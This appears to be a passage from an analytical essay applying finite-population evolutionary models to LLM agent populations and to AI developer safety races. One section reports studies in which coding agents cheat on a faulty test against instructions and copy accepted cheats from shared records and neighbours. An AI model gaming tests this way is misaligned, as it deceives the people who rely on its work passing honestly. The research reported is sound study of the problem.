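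All the models became more predictable in larger groups, but the group size at which chance stopped mattering varied widely. Two copies of Llama were enough for the pair "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White". The populations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

Group size can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

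These games are much simpler than real work, and populations that mix models might behave differently. In a variant where agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices, bias still grew with group size.

### The equation for infinitely many copies

Flint and colleagues also derived an equation for an infinite population. If x_k is the share of copies in memory state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

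where P_k(i, j) is the probability that a copy in state i moves to state k after meeting a copy in state j. The first term counts copies that leave state k as they add a new round to their memories, and the second counts copies that enter it. As in the derivation of the replicator equation, chance disappears when N goes to infinity.

If the model always repeats a word that fills its memory, agreement on either word is a resting point of this equation. In most cases, either only the favoured word's resting point is stable or both are. If both are stable, the starting point determines which word the population settles on. All copies start with empty memories, and from there the equation leads to the favoured word. A small population can drift by chance into the region that leads to the other word.

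Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy's first choice is a coin toss, and the disfavoured word wins only if more than 55% of the copies choose it at first. It would win 38% of the time with 10 copies, 14% with 100 and 0.07% with 1,000. If 51% were enough, it would still win about 2% of the time with 10,000 copies. So a population that starts close to the boundary has to be very large before chance stops mattering, which may explain why the thresholds differ so much.

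The copies make these choices independently even though they share weights. On test questions, copies of one model often make the same mistakes because the model gives one answer a high probability, but here it gives the options nearly equal probabilities.

For GPT-4o and the pair in the table, the equation is accurate with 1,000 copies, but with 10 copies it wrongly rules out a result that occurs in 28% of runs. It correctly predicts that large Llama populations never agree on "less" or "more", because neither resting point is stable. The number of copies needed for the equation to be reliable depends on the model and the convention, so it has to be measured for each combination.

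Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the models in an earlier naming-game study by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli might have been reproducing published results from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful word as the best move. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) counters that the models' answers assumed a single partner. If every agent had stuck to the first word that worked, different pairs would have kept different words and the population would not have agreed. The dispute has little bearing on N, because the effect of group size follows from the choice probabilities, wherever the model learned them.

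### An opinion that outlasts its cause

A group can also keep a habit that no copy remembers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent a list of all the others' current opinions and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

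P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured opinion 69% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the other opinion, about 94% of an infinite group will hold it forever. A finite group eventually switches to the favoured opinion by chance. In a large group, adding about 18 copies doubles the average time this takes.

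In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the newcomers left. The opinion existed only in the list that the agents kept showing each other, not in the weights or in any agent's memory.

The doubling rule assumes that conformity is equally strong in groups of every size. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that the strength of conformity depends on group size, and that groups above a critical size, which differs between models, fail to coordinate. So as a group grows, agents that see the whole group may agree less, whereas agents that meet in pairs usually become more predictable.

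### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a more harmful habit, cheating on programming tests. He gave agents problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade them to bypass the test and told them to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The models' weights never changed.

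| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A network with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| A network with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The networks had 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

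Some agents copied cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid chose what the agents saw in most of the record experiments, so those experiments are strong evidence that copies with the same weights pass behaviour to each other, but weaker evidence that the behaviour lasts. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the network experiment, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on the second problem.

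Other experiments found habits that last longer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating also spreads through shared memory, and that it grows or dies out depending on whether a factor measuring its spread is above or below one. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), ideas passed along chains of agents that lost their conversations after each meeting but kept their files. Some ideas survived ten meetings, and many changed as agents retold them in their own words. Such ideas show both inheritance and variation, with each instance counting as an individual.

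### Effective size for learned habits

Even for these habits, the number of copies can greatly overstate N. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman adapted the Wright–Fisher process to culture, including cases where one person teaches many pupils. Deffner and colleagues calculate an effective size for such traits by counting learners instead of offspring. If σ² is the variance in how many learners copy each individual, Ne is again (N − 1)/σ².

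Suppose only R of the N individuals serve as role models, and each learner copies one of them at random. Two learners have the same role model with probability 1/R, so Ne is R. If a thousand copies each take up a habit from one of five entries in a shared log, Ne is 5, and it would still be 5 with a million copies. If they all follow a single entry or prompt, Ne is 1, and anyone who edits that text changes the habit of every copy that follows it.

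A shared source can greatly lower Ne even if few copies use it. Suppose 10% of copies learn from one log entry and the rest learn from randomly chosen copies. The chance that two copies both learn from that entry is then 1%, which limits Ne to about 91 for a thousand copies and about 100 for a million. In the naming game, partners meet at random and no copy has special influence, so Ne should be of the same order as the number of copies.

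Ne also depends on the pattern of contacts. Deffner and colleagues find that a few highly connected individuals lower Ne, while mostly local learning can raise it above N by evening out influence. In Vaid's clustered networks, every agent had six neighbours. If each agent copied one of them at random, σ² would be 5/6 and Ne would be 306, more than the 256 agents.

But real agents don't copy at random. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. That is closer to selection for a method that works than to drift, and Ne does not measure selection. Ne can also be large when there is very little variety. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, strong conformity sharply lowered Ne at first, but Ne returned almost to N once nearly everyone had the same trait.

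### What depends on the weights

Each of Flint and colleagues' populations contained a single lineage, whether it had two copies or a million. Their results can't show how many individuals to count for a trait in the weights, because the weights did not vary. Forming a convention doesn't change the weights either. If 10,000 copies agree on a word and the provider then starts a new copy with an empty memory, the new copy makes its first choice with the same probabilities as the others did at the start.

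Even for conventions, the number of models can matter more when there are many copies. Suppose 100 companies each run a separate group of GPT-4o agents that must settle on "White" or "African". With three agents per group, about 60 groups would settle on "African" and 40 on "White". With 1,000 agents per group, all 100 would settle on "African". Adding copies removes the variety between groups, and some company may have to use a different model for a different convention to survive.

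Models also differ in how readily they copy a habit. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted in 84 of Vaid's trials, and it reported the faulty test every time. In a more susceptible model, cheating could spread through thousands of copies in an afternoon and disappear when the provider clears their memories, without changing the model's market share. Whether susceptible models stay on the market depends on the choices of developers and customers, and the copies of a lineage are not independent individuals for that question.

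A habit can move from memories into weights if a developer trains the next model on transcripts of the agents' work. All copies of the new model might then start with a habit that only some of the old copies had. Drift at this step would depend on the number of transcripts in the training data, just as drift in Gilestro's model depends on the number of samples. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data would have a lasting effect.

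## Where finite-population models are strained as well

A Moran-type model seems better suited than the replicator equation to a market with few developers because it includes randomness. But biologists designed such models for organisms that do not plan, do not choose their mutations and have had many generations to evolve. A market of four developers is small enough to work out exactly, so it is easy to see where these assumptions matter.

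### A race between four developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that race each other in pairs to build a dominant AI system. In one setting, a race takes 100 rounds and the winner gets a prize of 10,000. The two companies also share a revenue of 4 per round. A safe developer pays 1 per round for precautions. An unsafe developer skips them and works 1.5 times as fast, so it always beats a safe one to the prize. But it loses everything with probability p_r, and in each round there is a 50% chance that its shortcuts are discovered and it earns no revenue.

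If p_r is 0.8, two safe developers racing each other average 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones average 15.3 each. When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the unsafe developer averages 30.2 and the safe one 1.8.

Developers sometimes review their policy by comparing their average payoff with another developer's. They copy the other's policy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))),

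where π is payoff and β, the strength of selection, is 0.1. Han and colleagues use a population of 100. Suppose instead that there are four developers, and that in each cycle one of them, chosen at random, compares itself with one of the other three. The table gives the probability of each number of safe developers in the next cycle.

| Safe developers now | 0 next | 1 next | 2 next | 3 next | 4 next |
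|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.750 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.667 | 0.110 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, when two developers are safe, the average payoff is 18.2 for safe developers and 25.3 for unsafe ones. With probability 1/3, the reviewing developer is unsafe and compares itself with a safe one. It then copies the safe policy with probability 0.33, despite the lower payoff, so the number of safe developers rises with probability 0.11.

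Multiplying the starting distribution by this matrix five times gives the distribution after five cycles. The next table starts from two safe developers and shows results for both one and four reviews per cycle.

| Safe developers | After five cycles, one review per cycle | After five cycles, four reviews per cycle | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 70% | 74% |
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 0% |
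| 3 | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 9% | 24% | 26% |

### What the usual approximations get wrong

Researchers often replace the step-by-step process with a diffusion, in which a type's share changes randomly but continuously instead of in jumps. *When Can The Discrete Moran Process May Be Replaced By Wright-Fisher Diffusion?* (2019) notes that diffusions are generally easier to study. Alexandre and colleagues' formula for a type's chance of taking over comes from a diffusion and assumes a large population and an advantage of order 1/N. But in the race, a single review moves the share by 25 percentage points, and the payoff gaps can make one direction six times as likely as the other.

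When two of four developers start with the safe policy, a diffusion approximation that uses large-population payoffs gives that policy a 63% chance of taking over, while the exact figure is 26%. Most of the error comes from the payoffs. A developer cannot race itself, so each safe developer has only one safe rival among three. Correcting the payoffs lowers the diffusion estimate to 29%, but the exact calculation is then less work.

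A single Ne works no better. If the two policies had equal payoffs, multiplying the variance from one review by four would give an Ne of 3, while using the variance over four successive reviews would give 3.4. With a thousand developers, the two methods would differ by only about half an individual. A Wright–Fisher population of three also cannot be split evenly, so it cannot represent a market with two safe and two unsafe developers.

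Exact results can also be simple. In a Moran process with any population size N, a new type with advantage s is e^((N−1)s) times as likely to take over as one with an equal disadvantage. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (2013) builds on this relation.

### Interchangeable developers and one change at a time

The matrix has only five rows because it records how many developers are safe and ignores which ones. Ignoring which ones is reasonable for bacteria of one strain, but AI developers differ in size, funding and influence, and a small laboratory is more likely to copy the market leader than the leader is to copy it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem: models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them and coordinate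 what they do. The paper suggests hierarchical models, with interactions between agents and between organisations.

A model of four developers does not have to treat them as interchangeable. Tracking each one separately gives 2^4 = 16 states, which a laptop handles instantly. With 100 developers, it would give about 10^30 states, so the simplification is indispensable. The simplification is least accurate in small markets, but it is also least needed there. The matrix also keeps the number of developers constant, but extra states could represent entries and exits.

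Moran-type models also let only one individual change at a time. But several AI developers can release new models in the same month, or all change policy after the same accident. The model by Alexandre and colleagues partly addresses this problem by letting any fraction of the population change at once. In that model, a newcomer with a small advantage in a large population is at most twice as likely to take over as when individuals change one by one.

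That difference in the eventual outcome is modest, and the pace of change matters far more for a forecast over five cycles. With one review per cycle, 65% of markets still have both policies after five cycles, and 6% do with four reviews per cycle. The final distribution is the same in both cases, so someone who looked only at it would see no reason to measure the number of reviews per cycle.

### Variation on purpose

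New types in a Moran-type model usually arise by mutation, which is rare and has no preferred direction. Developers change AI models deliberately, and many developers can make the same change. For example, derivatives of public AI models mostly move towards permissive licences.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao study how much faster deliberate change is. As in their model of aligned lineages, each lineage inherits a probability of choosing the first of two actions. Here only one action succeeds in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest if its inherited probability matches the first action's probability of success. When Lo and Zhao raise that probability of success from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one.

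They compare three ways of adapting. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour never changes, so the better-adapted lineage has to displace the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and passes on what it has learned. Under agent-directed evolution, the poorly adapted lineage first tries out variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. It then keeps the best variant. The table shows the average time until the growth lost to poor adaptation falls to 1% of its initial value.

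| Kind of evolution | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

At three months per generation, 145 generations would take 36 years, and 6.2 generations would take about a year and a half. Darwinian evolution is slow here because the adapted lineage starts out rare, and the new behaviour would never spread if nobody had it at the start. The other two kinds of evolution can work even then. But slow learning can be worse than no learning, because it erodes the adapted lineage's advantage long before it closes the gap. If the lineage closes only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations.

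The speed comes partly from the assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The lineage then approaches the wrong target just as quickly, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, but very slowly if the target is nearly right. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.6, their formula for the long-run rate implies that the loss takes about 450 generations to fall a hundredfold. This model too leaves out drift, so it predicts how fast a behaviour spreads but not how likely a small market is to lose it by chance.

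A Moran-type model can include deliberate change by making some mutations more likely than others. Suppose that whenever all four developers in the race are unsafe, there is a 5% chance per cycle that one of them adopts the safe policy on principle, and that once all four are safe, none ever deliberately abandons that policy. The market is then certain to end up safe. But a lone safe developer wins over the other three only 3.5% of the time, so an unsafe market would take about 720 cycles, or 180 years, on average to become safe.

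### Imitation without foresight

In the race model, developers copy whoever earns more. Real companies often do not know what a rival's policy earns, and they may have other reasons to copy it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar race in pairs. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, people played no more safely at 90% than at 60%. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe action if their opponent had just done so or if they were falling behind. Players can respond to a rival's behaviour and position in these ways without copying whoever earns more.

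Fernández Domingos and Han reply by adding strategies that respond to the opponent. Their evolutionary model has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The model reproduces the broad pattern across risk levels, but it fits best with β = 0.01, compared with 2 in their standard setting, and with players trying strategies at random 5% of the time. At β = 0.01, a payoff gap of 10 raises the chance of copying from 0.50 to only 0.52, so the fit is weak evidence that players imitate based on payoff. It is also uncertain how well individuals in a short game represent companies.

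Imitators also do not consider what would happen if everyone did the same. This matters most if all four developers enter the same race instead of meeting in pairs. Suppose p_r is 0.9. If all four are safe, each averages 25 per round. A developer that switches to the unsafe policy averages 15, so one that thinks ahead stays safe. But if one switches, perhaps by mistake, the three safe developers earn almost nothing, because they can no longer win the prize. Imitators therefore copy the unsafe developer, and once all four are unsafe, each averages about 4.

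In strategic analysis of a few players, the usual approach in economics, an outcome is stable if no developer could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In this race, an all-safe market is stable if p_r is above about 0.83, whereas under imitation, selection opposes the safe policy unless a setback is almost certain. With so few developers, each with lawyers and forecasters, strategic analysis seems the more realistic starting point. Its weakness is that an all-unsafe market is also stable, since a lone safe developer would average only 1.4, and the analysis does not give the probabilities of the two outcomes. The transition matrix does this well.

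### What 100 players do to published conclusions

Han and colleagues report how often each policy prevails in the long run if developers very occasionally try a new one at random. For races with a large prize, they find that selection favours the safe policy if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

where s is the relative speed of unsafe developers. With s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.78. Everyone would be better off safe whenever p_r is above 0.33, so Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 a dilemma zone, where regulation should promote safety. Above 0.78 they expect regulation to have no effect, because developers choose safety anyway.

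The boundary of 0.78 holds only for a large population. The same reasoning for N developers gives

p_r > 1 − (N − 2)/(s(3N − 2)),

which is 0.87 for four developers and 1 for two. A risk of 0.8 therefore lies outside the dilemma zone with 100 developers but inside it with four. With the full payoffs, including revenue from each round, selection at this risk favours the safe policy in populations of ten or more and the unsafe one in smaller populations. Han and colleagues also consider races with more than two teams, which raise the boundary to 0.94 for five teams. That calculation again draws the teams from a large population. In describing the population as a set of virtual players, they make no claim that 100 is the number of real developers.

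Another problem with the long-run figures is how long a market can take to reach them. At a risk of 0.8, a market of four developers would be safe about 11% of the time in the long run, and a market of 100 practically always. But if a developer in a uniform market tries the other policy once every 100 cycles, it takes roughly 300 cycles, or 75 years, before the starting point of the market of four stops mattering. In a market of 100 where everyone is unsafe, the policy of a lone safe developer spreads to all the others with a probability of only about 8 × 10^−14. Even with one such attempt per cycle, the switch to safety would take trillions of years.

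Until then, the starting point largely determines the result. In a market of four developers, the safe policy eventually takes over with probability 0.04, 0.26 or 0.71 if one, two or three of them start with it. In a market of 100, half of them safe at the start, the probability is 0.96. Defenders of long-run results can say that these results show which way selection pushes, whatever the starting point. That is useful for comparing regulations, but anyone forecasting the next five cycles needs to know which policies developers follow today.

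LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, also use a population of 100, but their individuals are AI researchers, who work in groups of up to 20 and decide whether to follow an ethical guideline. Following it takes a fraction of each researcher's resources. If too few members follow it, everyone in the group may suffer a loss. LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation does best when groups are small, following the guideline takes few resources and the perceived risk is high. They recommend agreements within small groups, such as single laboratories.

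They calculate average payoffs as if each group came from an infinite population, so the direction of selection depends on the size of the groups and not on the number of researchers. The number of researchers does affect how much time the population spends cooperating. They also report that the direction is the same for any strength of selection and any rate of random experimentation short of complete randomness.

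But the advice about small groups depends on there being other groups to compare with. If four developers make up the whole market and all sign one agreement, they succeed or fail together. Those that ignore the agreement always earn more than those that follow it, by exactly the cost of following it, so imitation always favours ignoring it. Suppose the agreement works if two of the four comply, compliance costs 1% of a developer's resources, and failure would cost every developer half. If two comply, neither gains by leaving, since it would save 1% and lose 50%. Developers that imitate higher earners would leave anyway, because the two that don't comply are 1% better off.

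LaCroix and Mohseni apply their findings to an ethics recommendation for UNESCO's 193 member states. The individuals are then countries instead of researchers. If the recommendation is a single agreement, all the countries are in one group, and LaCroix and Mohseni acknowledge that the advice about small groups is hard to follow in that case. They suggest leaving the details to each state.

### Simulated developers

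Exact calculation becomes impractical when developers have long memories. If each of four developers remembers everyone's policies from the last five cycles, there are 2^20 possible histories, or about a million. An agent-based simulation avoids listing them by following each developer through many runs and counting the results. It can also include developers of different sizes, deliberate changes and forecasts of what rivals will do. But every such feature needs a rule, and with only a few cycles of history there is little evidence for choosing one rule over another.

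Language models can also play the developers, which avoids writing the rules by hand. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier models play idealised races and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people did. It compared these results with a finite-population model in which the most common strategy varies with the maximum risk: always playing unsafe at 10%, starting unsafe and then copying the opponent at 60%, and starting safe and then copying the opponent at 90%. The paper uses the finite-population model only as a rough benchmark, because a language model playing against itself under instructions is not a sample from an evolving population. Its choices come from its training and the prompt, not from strategies spreading because they earned more. A thousand runs of the same model are also a poor substitute for independent developers.
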